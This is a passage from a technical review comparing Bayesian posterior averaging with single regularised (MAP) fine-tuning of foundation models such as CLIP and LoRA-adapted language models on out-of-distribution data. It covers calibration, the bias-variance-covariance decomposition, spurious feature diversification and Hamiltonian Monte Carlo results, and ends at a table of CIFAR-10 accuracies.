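# Posterior Diversity and Out-of-Distribution Generalisation in Fine-Tuned Foundation Models

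## What is being compared?

Posterior diversity is how much a model's plausible parameter settings differ from one another, given the same training data. Out-of-distribution generalisation is how well a model performs on data unlike its training data. Fine-tuning adapts a large pretrained model to a narrower task, usually by finding one good setting of the adjustable parameters. A Bayesian procedure instead collects many settings that are plausible given the training data and averages their predictions. The average may hold up better on unfamiliar data, since settings that give similar predictions on the training examples may give different predictions elsewhere. The competing hypothesis is that a single setting, kept close to the pretrained model by a penalty, will do as well with much less computation.

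### Foundation models and how people adapt them

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Their examples include the language model GPT-3 and the image-text model CLIP. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task needs its own complete copy of the model, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion weights. Methods that need less storage freeze the pretrained weights and train a small set of added numbers, called the adapted parameters and written θ.

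Prompt learning is the usual cheap method for CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each candidate class, and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector $w_i$. With $f$ for the image's vector and τ for a constant that CLIP learned in pretraining, the probability of class $i$ is

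$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau)}.$$

Results depend heavily on the prompt's wording. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found that adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy on one dataset by more than 5 percent. Its method, CoOp, replaces the words around the class name with trainable vectors. By default it uses 16 vectors with 512 entries each, so θ has 8,192 numbers. Training adjusts only these numbers, by gradient descent through the frozen text encoder. In the standard version all classes share the same vectors, so a user can put them in front of a class name absent from training. Recent work such as *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) still starts from this set-up.

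For language models the common choice is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learned a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than either dimension. A square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, while the two factors of a rank-8 correction have under 200,000 in total. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so $BA$ is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. After training, the user can add $BA$ into $W_0$ and run the adapted model at the original speed. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

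### Regularised fine-tuning as a MAP estimate

Write $D$ for the training set of inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$. Plain fine-tuning picks the setting under which the observed labels are most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate or MLE:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{MLE}}=\arg\min_\theta\; -\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

With few examples this tends to overfit. A standard remedy adds a penalty for moving away from a reference point $\theta_0$:

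$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\; -\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

Ordinary weight decay sets $\theta_0$ to zero. In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) argued that zero is the wrong target for a pretrained network and set $\theta_0$ to the pretrained weights instead. This beat ordinary weight decay on their image tasks, and they recommended it as the baseline for transfer learning. The penalty is still used, for example for full fine-tuning in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a study of how models pick up hidden traits from training data.

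The penalty has a second reading. Bayes' rule combines a prior $p(\theta)$, which describes the settings considered plausible before any training, with the likelihood of the data:

$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior. Suppose the prior is a Gaussian centred on $\theta_0$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Its negative logarithm is $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is therefore the training loss plus this quadratic term, which equals the penalised objective when $\lambda=1/\sigma^2$. A stronger penalty corresponds to a narrower prior. Minimising the penalised loss finds the highest point of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Regularised fine-tuning and Bayesian averaging can therefore start from the same prior,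 data and posterior, but regularised fine-tuning keeps only the MAP estimate, while Bayesian averaging averages predictions over the posterior.

For LoRA the correspondence needs some care. Practitioners usually apply weight decay to $A$ and $B$, and since $BA=0$ means the pretrained model, decay towards zero here does pull towards the pretrained weights. Kuśmierczyk, da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, worked out what zero-mean Gaussian priors on the two factors imply for their product. The entries of $BA$ have mean zero and variance $r\sigma^4$, and the model's outputs scatter around those of the pretrained model. But the prior on $BA$ itself is not Gaussian (its tails are heavier, especially at low rank), and the penalty on the factors does not measure the distance moved. As *GPart* (2026) points out, it controls only an upper bound on that distance:

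$$\lVert BA\rVert\le\tfrac12\left(\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2\right).$$

*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) describes the effect more exactly. Penalising the factors is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours low-rank corrections. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) states that weight decay is equivalent to a squared penalty only under plain stochastic gradient descent. Many LoRA experiments use AdamW, which rescales its gradient steps but not the decay, so "MAP" describes them only approximately.

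Other regularisers do not measure distance in parameter space. Early stopping ends training before the parameters have moved far, which Li and colleagues describe as an implicit bias towards the starting point. Other methods penalise changes in the model's features or outputs. In *Self-regulating Prompts*, Khattak, Wasim and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP prompts with extra losses that keep the image and text features, and the output probabilities, close to those of the unadapted model. They objected that early stopping protects performance on new classes at the expense of the training task. Their losses also have a Bayesian interpretation, since a penalty $\Omega(\theta)$ corresponds to a prior proportional to $\exp(-\Omega(\theta))$ if that expression has a finite integral. Their method, PromptSRC, also averages the prompt vectors from successive passes through the training data, so a strong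 "single-setting" baseline may already include some averaging of weights.

### Averaging over the posterior

A Bayesian model average uses the whole posterior, weighting each setting's prediction by that setting's posterior probability:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,\theta_s).$$

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so practitioners draw $S$ settings from an approximation to the posterior and average over them. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur et al., 2026), a benchmark of such methods for LoRA, uses $S = 10$. An ensemble of separately trained models has the same form, and *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker et al., 2023) treats it as a crude posterior approximation made of a few isolated points.

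MAP is the limit of the posterior as it shrinks to a single point. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) checks this directly by setting the posterior variance near zero. The Bayesian method then scored 77.81 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, compared with 77.70 percent for ordinary LoRA.

Suppose three posterior samples classify the same input into one of two classes, and assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the correct class. The third sample's prediction is wrong, but the average is 0.6, so the combined model's prediction is correct, though less confident than the first sample's. But if the probabilities were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the average would be 0.43, and the combined prediction would be wrong even though two of the three samples were right.

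Averaging the weights instead builds one new setting, $\bar\theta=(\theta_1+\theta_2+\theta_3)/3$, and runs the model once. The three probabilities do not determine what this new model will predict. In the special case where the score before the final sigmoid is linear in θ, the new model's score is the average of the three scores, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.64. In a deep network, the result could be better or worse than any of the three.

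LoRA shows how averaging weights can differ from averaging predictions. Flipping the sign of every entry in both $A$ and $B$ leaves $BA$ unchanged, so the original adapter and the flipped one make identical predictions, and so does the average of those predictions. But averaging the two adapters factor by factor sets both $A$ and $B$ to zero, which gives back the pretrained model. (Averaging the products $BA$ avoids this problem, but the result can have a higher rank.) Weight averaging is attractive because the averaged model needs only one pass through the network, while averaging ten predictions needs ten. Whether one averaged set of weights does as well is an empirical question.

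### Four ways for test data to differ

"Out-of-distribution" covers several situations, and a method that copes with one may fail at another.

*Altered inputs.* The task and classes stay the same, but the inputs are degraded. Samplawski and colleagues trained models to answer yes-or-no questions about radiology images, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the test images.

*New classes.* In the base-to-novel test, a CLIP prompt is trained on half of a dataset's classes and then tested on each half. The score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is lower when the accuracies are unequal, for the same average. For example, accuracies of 80 and 60 percent give 68.6, while 70 on both gives 70.

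*New domains.* The classes stay the same but the source of the data changes, from photographs to sketches or from one hospital to another. The shift is similar when a language model trained on elementary science questions is tested on questions about law. Seligmann and colleagues preferred WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications, to the artificial corruptions of earlier tests. But they traced much of the performance drop on one WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, to batch normalisation, a component of the network, and judged that dataset less useful for a fair comparison.

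*New task formats.* The problem stays the same but its presentation changes. In the benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues, a model learns to evaluate logic circuits drawn as diagrams and is then tested on the same kind of circuit written as a formula, or the reverse.

Some tests mix these. Cross-dataset transfer trains a prompt on one dataset and applies it to others, so classes and image style can change together. *ReBaPL* (Bendou, Ezzahir and colleagues, 2025) uses it alongside the base-to-novel and domain tests.

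### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test questions for which the class with the highest probability is the right one. It ignores how high that probability was. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes it into account:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

The penalty is small when the right answer gets a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the example above, the three samples have penalties of 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20, which average to 0.61, while the averaged prediction of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.51. Because the logarithm is concave, the NLL of the averaged prediction is never worse than the mean NLL of the members. This does not guarantee an improvement over the MAP setting, which is not a random member and may well have a better NLL than the members' mean.

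Calibration concerns whether confidence matches success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

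Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$. A model with a low ECE is not necessarily useful. If two classes are equally common, a model that assigns each a probability of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them. ECE also does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so Seligmann and colleagues report a signed version that is negative for overconfident models.

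Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. It divides all of the model's raw scores by one number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. The user chooses $T$ to minimise NLL on held-out data. Values above 1 make the probabilities less extreme, and the ranking of the classes never changes. Suppose a model answers ten two-class questions, each with confidence 0.99, and gets eight right. Its accuracy is 0.8, its ECE is 0.19 and its NLL is 0.93. A temperature of about 3.3 lowers every confidence to 0.8. ECE drops to zero and NLL to 0.50, while the ten answers stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the scores that never changes an answer.

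The effect is just as large in real models. The figures below, from Samplawski and colleagues, are for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, after LoRA training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. BLoB is a Bayesian method that learns a mean and a variance for each entry of $A$ and averages ten samples.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no penalty (MLE) | 0.807 | 0.168 | 1.424 |
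| One adapter, weight decay 0.01 (MAP) | 0.803 | 0.172 | 1.544 |
| MLE with temperature scaling | 0.807 | 0.044 | 0.582 |
| Bayesian average (BLoB) | 0.826 | 0.033 | 0.477 |

Fitting a single temperature achieves almost nine tenths of the two-thirds reduction in NLL between the first and last rows, so comparing only those rows would give the posterior too much credit. No temperature can produce the two-point gain in accuracy, so accuracy and calibration should be judged separately. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends temperature scaling to remove a confounder before comparing models. However, the ARC-Easy test questions come from the same source as the training questions. Guo and colleagues assume such a match when they fit $T$, and under a distribution shift the fitted value may no longer suit the data.

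### Three meanings of diversity

Claims that an average works because its members are "diverse" can refer to quite different measurements.

Parameter diversity is the distance between parameter settings, such as $\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert$. It is easy to compute, but it can be large even when the settings define the same model, as with the sign-flipped LoRA adapters.

Diversity of representations is how much the internal vectors that the settings produce for the same inputs differ. Bendou and colleagues increase this diversity among their prompt samples, using distances between whole distributions of representations, because they want prompts that function differently, not just prompts with different numerical values. However, two sets of representations can differ and still lead to the same answers.

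Diversity of predictions is variation in the output probabilities. One can measure it by counting how often two samples choose different classes, or by subtracting the average uncertainty of the samples from the uncertainty of their averaged prediction. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the samples at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 score 0.14 on the second measure, and three samples at 0.6 score zero, although the averaged prediction is 0.6 in both cases. Only this kind of diversity can directly change the result of a Bayesian model average. If all the samples give the same probabilities on a test input, averaging them gives those probabilities again, however far apart their parameters are.

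### The question

The question is whether, on shifted data, averaging the predictions of many parameter settings from the posterior works better than using a single regularised setting. Both approaches use the same pretrained model and training set, and adapt the same parameters.

The comparison is informative only if the single setting is a fair baseline, and the label "MAP" does not guarantee that. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) uses the MAP baseline from Bayesian Adaptation Gym, a single adapter trained by AdamW with weight decay of 0.01. In the ARC-Easy figures, that baseline is no better than using no penalty at all. This may be because the penalty is so weak. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a common value for LoRA, it shrinks the parameters by one part in a million per step, or about half a percent over the benchmark's 5,000 steps, which amounts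 to a very wide prior. A Bayesian method that beats this baseline has therefore beaten nearly unregularised fine-tuning. Bendou and colleagues also describe existing prompt-learning methods as MAP estimates, but the training objective they give for those methods has no prior term. The strength of the penalty should also depend on the size of the adapter. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that the best prior precision $1/\sigma^2$ falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt r$, so a fixed value means a different prior at each rank.

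Bayesian methods can also add components besides averaging. The full version of *Bayesian-LoRA* reached 81.60 percent on OpenBookQA, almost four points above its collapsed, single-setting form. But the collapsed form also lacked a normalising flow, a trainable transformation that gives the posterior a more flexible shape, so we cannot attribute the gain to averaging alone.

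## Why might averaging several adapted models help on shifted data?

### Many settings fit the same few examples

The case for averaging begins with a shortage of data. A CoOp prompt has thousands of trainable parameters, and a user may have only a few labelled images per class. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a learning problem with more parameters than data points is inherently underspecified. Many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer any one.

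Models that fit the training data equally well can disagree on shifted data, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose a model predicts $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, where $x_1$ encodes an animal's shape and $x_2$ the background behind it. In training the two always agree, so every input is $(1,1)$ with label 1 or $(-1,-1)$ with label −1. Any setting with $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$ fits these data exactly. But on a test image that combines the shape of one class with the background of the other, $(1,-1)$, the settings $(1,0)$, $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$ predict 1, 0 and −1. More training images of the same kind would not help choose between these settings, because all three would fit them equally well.

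*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) defines the set of functions that are nearly optimal on the training distribution, and notes that one cannot distinguish them using held-out data from that distribution. Validation accuracy on such data is therefore an unreliable way to choose a model for other distributions, as *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues. Someone who cannot choose among the models can at least hedge by averaging them.

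The amount of disagreement between settings varies widely. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language-model-style networks that differed only in their random seeds. The training text consisted of geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. They then fine-tuned each network to compute the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities, using examples that never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. The median network scored 0.89 on new examples of that kind, but accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

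Real data can show much less disagreement between settings, which makes averaging less useful as a hedge. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports an average standard deviation of 2.6 percent on shifted data and 2.0 percent on unshifted data, excluding two datasets with small test groups. The difference may be small because WILDS supplies several training domains and a shifted validation set.

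In Yang and Park's experiment, most of the disagreement also came from pretraining. They fine-tuned seven of the networks fourteen times each, changing the order of the data each time. The results varied far less between these runs than between pretraining runs, except for networks near the threshold of generalising at all. Averaging adapters trained on one checkpoint samples only the smaller variation from fine-tuning.

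### Bias, variance and covariance

How much averaging helps depends on how the models' errors relate to one another. Ueda and Nakano published a decomposition for averaged predictions in 1996, and Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) applied it to shifted data in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

Take one test input with correct answer $y$. Training involves chance, so the prediction $f_m$ of model $m$ is a random quantity. Assume that all $M$ models come from the same kind of training procedure, so that each prediction has the same mean $\bar f$ and the same variance, and each pair has the same covariance. The expected squared error of the average is its squared bias plus its variance:

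$$\mathbb E\Bigl(y-\frac1M\sum_m f_m\Bigr)^2=(y-\bar f)^2+\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_m f_m\Bigr).$$

The variance of a sum contains $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by $M^2$ gives

$$\text{expected error}=\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}.$$

Suppose the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.03. A single model then has an expected error of 0.07. Averaging three uncorrelated models cuts the variance to a third, which lowers the error to 0.05. But if the models have a correlation of 0.9, their covariance is 0.027 and the error is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.018 = 0.068. Adding more models hardly helps, since even an infinite number would leave an error of 0.067.

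Samples from a posterior are independent once the training set is fixed. They covary when the training set or pretrained checkpoint can vary, because a different one would have moved all of them together. If we treat both as fixed, the error the samples share counts as bias instead of covariance. Averaging does not remove it in either case.

The covariance cannot exceed the variance, so under these assumptions the average has an expected error no higher than that of a typical member. The average may not beat a single regularised setting, however, because a penalty also reduces variance, though it usually adds some bias. If a penalty brought the variance down to 0.01 and raised the squared bias to 0.045, the single setting would have an error of 0.055. This is higher than the error from averaging three uncorrelated models, but lower than the error from averaging any number of models with a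 covariance of 0.027.

### The extra condition for averaging weights

Averaging weights adds a fourth term. Write $\bar\theta$ for the averaged weights and $\Delta_m=\theta_m-\bar\theta$ for each model's distance from them. If the network's output changes smoothly with its weights,

$$f(x,\theta_m)=f(x,\bar\theta)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\bar\theta)^\top\Delta_m+O(\lVert\Delta_m\rVert^2).$$

The $\Delta_m$ sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel in the average over models. The model with averaged weights therefore predicts nearly the average of the individual models' predictions, with a difference on the order of the largest squared distance. Ramé and colleagues call this the locality term.

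Requiring the models' weights to stay close makes it harder to reduce the covariance term. Models that make different predictions have lower covariance, but their weights usually have to be further apart, and averaging the weights then no longer approximates averaging the predictions. The sign-flipped LoRA adapters are an extreme case of this failure. Ramé and colleagues relax the requirement in their method, DiWA. They start all runs from the same pretrained weights, keep the training settings similar, and require only that error stays low along the straight line between any two solutions. Averaging predictions does not require this condition.

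### Which shifts raise which term

Ramé and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, where the inputs change (for example, from photographs to sketches), from correlation shift, where the relation between inputs and labels changes. They argue that averaging helps with diversity shift, which raises variance, but not with correlation shift, which raises bias.

For bias, let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the correct labelling rules in training and at test time, and assume that the average model is almost perfect on the training domain. The expected squared bias is then approximately

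$$\int_{\text{familiar }x}(f_T-f_S)^2\,p_T(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{new }x}(f_T-\bar f)^2\,p_T(x)\,dx,$$

where $p_T$ is the distribution of test inputs and "new" means that an input had zero probability in training. The number of models does not appear. ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label can reverse at test time, fits this account. A single model averaged 51.7 percent there, compared with 51.3 for twenty averaged predictions and 50.8 for twenty averaged sets of weights.

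The argument about variance needs stronger assumptions. The network must be wide enough to behave like a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of random functions. Its kernel $K(x,x')$ measures how strongly training on $x'$ affects the prediction at $x$. If every training input $x_i$ also has the same value $K(x_i,x_i)=\lambda$, and training inputs barely affect one another, then

$$\text{var}(x)\approx K(x,x)-\frac1\lambda\sum_i K(x,x_i)^2.$$

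The subtracted sum is large near the training data, so the variance is small there, but far away almost nothing is subtracted and the models' predictions can differ more. The same formula gives the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, so it describes posterior samples at least as directly as it describes the separate training runs that Ramé and colleagues considered.

The two shifts are not cleanly divided, because unfamiliar inputs raise both the variance and, through the integral over new inputs, the bias. The formula also gives only the variance, but the benefit of averaging depends on how far the variance exceeds the covariance. If a new domain moves all the adapted models' predictions in the same direction, variance and covariance both grow and averaging helps little. It is also unclear how well the formula describes prompt learning, where a few thousand trained parameters act through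 a frozen encoder.

### Jensen's inequality and log loss

The guarantee that an averaged prediction has an NLL no worse than its members' mean needs none of these assumptions. It follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. The function $-\log$ is convex, so if $p_1,\dots,p_S$ are the probabilities that $S$ posterior samples assign to the right answer,

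$$-\log\Bigl(\frac1S\sum_s p_s\Bigr)\le\frac1S\sum_s\bigl(-\log p_s\bigr).$$

This holds for every input, and so for any test set, however far it has shifted. The two sides are equal only if all the samples assign the same probability. When the $p_s$ differ only slightly, the gap is roughly $v/(2\bar p^2)$, where $\bar p$ is their mean and $v$ their variance, so it grows as the predictions become more diverse.

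A wider gap can come with a worse average, because members also become more diverse when one of them becomes badly wrong. In the earlier example with samples at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, lowering the last one to 0.1 widens the gap from 0.10 to 0.34 but raises the penalty of the average from 0.51 to 0.63.

Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, extended the argument to the number of members. They assumed exchangeable predictions, meaning that the order of the models carries no information, and proved that expected loss never rises as an ensemble grows if the loss is convex. Log loss and squared error are convex, but classification error is not. For independent members and under further conditions, they showed that accuracy eventually improves with size on inputs where an infinitely large ensemble would be right, and gets worse where it would be wrong. On images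 of skin lesions, log loss fell steadily as they added members, while overall accuracy showed no clear trend. A shift that increases the share of inputs on which the infinite ensemble is wrong could therefore make averaging reduce accuracy, even though the guarantee for log loss still holds.

The guarantee also does not cover a comparison with a well-regularised MAP estimate. If the samples give the right answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, for a penalty of 0.51. A MAP estimate that gives the right answer a probability of 0.65 has a lower penalty of 0.43.

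The two-parameter model of shape and background gives a more general reason for caution, because averaging its predictions over the posterior greatly improves on a random sample but not on the MAP estimate. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero and Gaussian label noise, the posterior is Gaussian, so its mean, close to $(0.5,0.5)$, is also the MAP estimate. Because the model is linear in θ, the averaged prediction is exactly the prediction at that mean. On the conflicting input $(1,-1)$, the average and the MAP estimate both predict 0, while individual posterior samples predict anything from well below −1 to well above 1.

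Two-class classification behaves similarly if the score is linear in θ and the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate. Averaging then moves the probabilities towards 0.5, which may improve calibration, but it never changes which class is more probable. Averaging can therefore beat MAP on two-class accuracy only through something these assumptions exclude, such as a score that is nonlinear in θ or a posterior that is skewed or multimodal.

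### Different misleading features

In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation that directly concerns accuracy. They distinguish invariant features, such as an animal's shape, which indicate the class everywhere, from spurious features, such as the background, which do so only in the training data. They argue that it can be enough for different models to rely on different spurious features, whereas much earlier research tried to make models ignore such features.

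In one example, the training images show dogs with black fur on floors, cows with dotted fur on grass and camels with brown fur on sand. One model classifies by shape and background, and another by shape and fur. The test image shows a dog with brown fur on grass. The first model scores dog, cow and camel at 0.4, 0.6 and 0, because the cows in training stood on grass. The second scores them at 0.4, 0 and 0.6, because the camels in training had brown fur. Both models are wrong, but averaging their scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined prediction is correctly dog.

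The formal setup has three classes. In training, every feature points to the right class. At test time, the invariant features still do, but each spurious feature is unreliable with probability $p$, in which case it points to one of the three classes at random. A model's score for a class is the number of the model's features that point to that class, plus a little noise.

Consider a model that has learned two invariant and three spurious features. It picks a wrong class outright only if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, which has probability $2(p/3)^3$. If two point to one wrong class and one to the other, the right class ties for first place and wins half the time. This has probability $6(p/3)^3$. The expected accuracy is

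$$1-2\Bigl(\frac p3\Bigr)^3-\frac12\cdot6\Bigl(\frac p3\Bigr)^3=1-\frac{5p^3}{27},$$

or 0.865 at $p=0.9$. (The proposition in the paper's main text has $p^3/9$ instead of $5p^3/27$, but the proof and the simulations support the larger figure.) Now average this model with another that has learned two different invariant features and three different spurious ones. A wrong class wins outright only if at least five of the six spurious features point to it, and accuracy rises to 0.973. If the two models share one feature of each kind, the figure is 0.946. If they share all their features, averaging changes nothing, and if one model is much weaker than the other, the average can be worse than the stronger model alone.

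The formal model also suggests why averaging weights can beat averaging predictions. A feature that both models learned counts four times in the averaged weights but twice in the averaged predictions. This extra weight helps if the shared features are mostly invariant, which Lin and colleagues consider likely but describe as a conjecture.

The main idea was tested on two versions of a handwritten-digit dataset. In one, each image has 32 coloured patches, and each patch is a separate spurious feature. In the other, all the patches have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature. The table gives accuracy in percent at $p=0.8$ for small networks trained from different random starting points.

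| Networks averaged | 32 spurious features | One spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 56.0 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 62.0 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 63.5 | 27.7 |
| 16 | 64.9 | 27.8 |

When Lin and colleagues blacked out individual patches, they found that the networks trained on 32 features did rely on different subsets of them. The contrast between the columns also fits the decomposition, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. Errors caused by a feature that only some models learn are part of the variance, while errors caused by a feature that every model learns are part of the bias, so sixteen networks do no better on them than one.

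The theory assumes that spurious features fail independently of one another. Many real shifts violate this assumption. For example, moving from photographs to sketches removes colour, texture and background at once. The theory also considers only average accuracy over random shifts, so an average of models can still fail badly on a particular shift that causes errors in most of them.

### Evidence from CLIP, and BANG

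Lin and colleagues examined WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the large model CLIP before and after fine-tuning on the ImageNet photo collection. On five shifted variants of ImageNet, the averaged model was right on many images that both original models got wrong. It was wrong where both were right on only about 0.5 percent of images in each dataset. These results show that the errors partly cancel, but not that spurious features caused them. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction do suggest that the two original models used different features.

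Averaging cancels errors best when the models are about equally confident, because a very confident model dominates the average even when it is wrong. Fine-tuned CLIP is far too confident on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, its accuracy was 37 percent and its mean confidence was over 70 percent. Calibrating one model by rescaling its scores can change the accuracy of the average, even though it does not change that model's own answers.

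BANG (balanced averaging) addresses this by fine-tuning with label smoothing, which replaces a target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Both reduce overconfidence. BANG then averages the fine-tuned weights with those of the original CLIP. This raised mean accuracy on the five variants from 63.0 percent for WiSE-FT to 64.9 percent, with almost no change on ImageNet itself.

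Part of the gain may come from the new training recipe rather than better balance, because the recipe also improved the fine-tuned model on its own, from 53.8 to 56.6 percent. To test the effect of balance separately, Lin and colleagues kept the ordinary fine-tuned model and gave it a smaller share in the average. This reached 64.1 percent, which recovered more than half of the gain. But they chose the best share separately for each shifted dataset, which a user without labelled test data could not do. The result is also only weak evidence for Bayesian averaging. WiSE-FT and BANG combine a pretrained model with a fine-tuned one, whereas samples from a single posterior have all adapted to the same task and are less likely to differ so much in confidence.

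### Tests and extensions since 2025

Lin and colleagues' digit networks started from different random weights, so they could easily learn different features. Adapted models, however, share a frozen network. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) considers several small classifiers on top of one frozen feature extractor, and argues that ordinary training can lead them to similar decisions even if their parameters differ. The classifiers all receive the same features, labels and training objective. The paper proposes an extra objective that rewards disagreement away from the training data. It aims to detect unfamiliar inputs rather than classify them correctly, but the concern applies equally to posterior samples of an adapter. In the decomposition, similar decisions correspond to a covariance close to the variance.

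*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that ensembles of small language models did better on shifted data than larger single models, which supports the case for averaging. Attempts to make models differ in more useful ways had mixed results. A method that steered networks away from the simplest features worked on a toy image task but was ineffective on harder ones. Restricting training to difficult examples either led to the same solutions as a random ensemble or ran into spurious correlations.

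A single model can also benefit from diversity in its training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) describes fine-tuning two vision-language models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on a growing number of kinds of spurious correlation, then testing them on kinds absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the unseen kinds rose with the number of kinds in training, but accuracy on images without spurious correlations fell. The method also requires someone to collect examples of misleading features in advance. Averaging doesn't require such examples, but it depends on the models having learned different features on their own.

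## When can averaging over the posterior do harm?

In the two-parameter model of shape and background, the training inputs never varied along the direction $(1,-1)$, so posterior samples disagreed about images with conflicting features. Averaging their predictions did no harm, because in a linear model the average equals the MAP prediction. Neural networks are not linear in their weights, and the same kind of disagreement can make the averaged prediction much less accurate than the MAP prediction.

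### Sampling the posterior almost exactly

Most Bayesian methods for neural networks approximate the posterior crudely, so a bad result may come from the approximation. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, largely removed this doubt by using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the parameters as the position of a particle sliding over a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. Each iteration gives the particle a random push and follows its motion in many small steps, using gradients from the whole training set. An accept-or-reject rule then corrects the error from taking finite steps. With enough iterations, the visited positions are distributed according to the true posterior.

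They applied HMC to ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, using 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample needed about 70,000 steps, and the full run of 720 samples used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. Separate chains still differed in some weights, but they agreed on about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities by a standard convergence test.

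The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test images and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains versions of those images with corruptions such as noise and blur at five intensities. SGLD is a sampler that needs less compute and adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps.

| Method | Original images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| One network (SGD with weight decay) | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| HMC average | 89.6 | 70.9 |
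| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| SGLD average | 89.3 | 78.8 |

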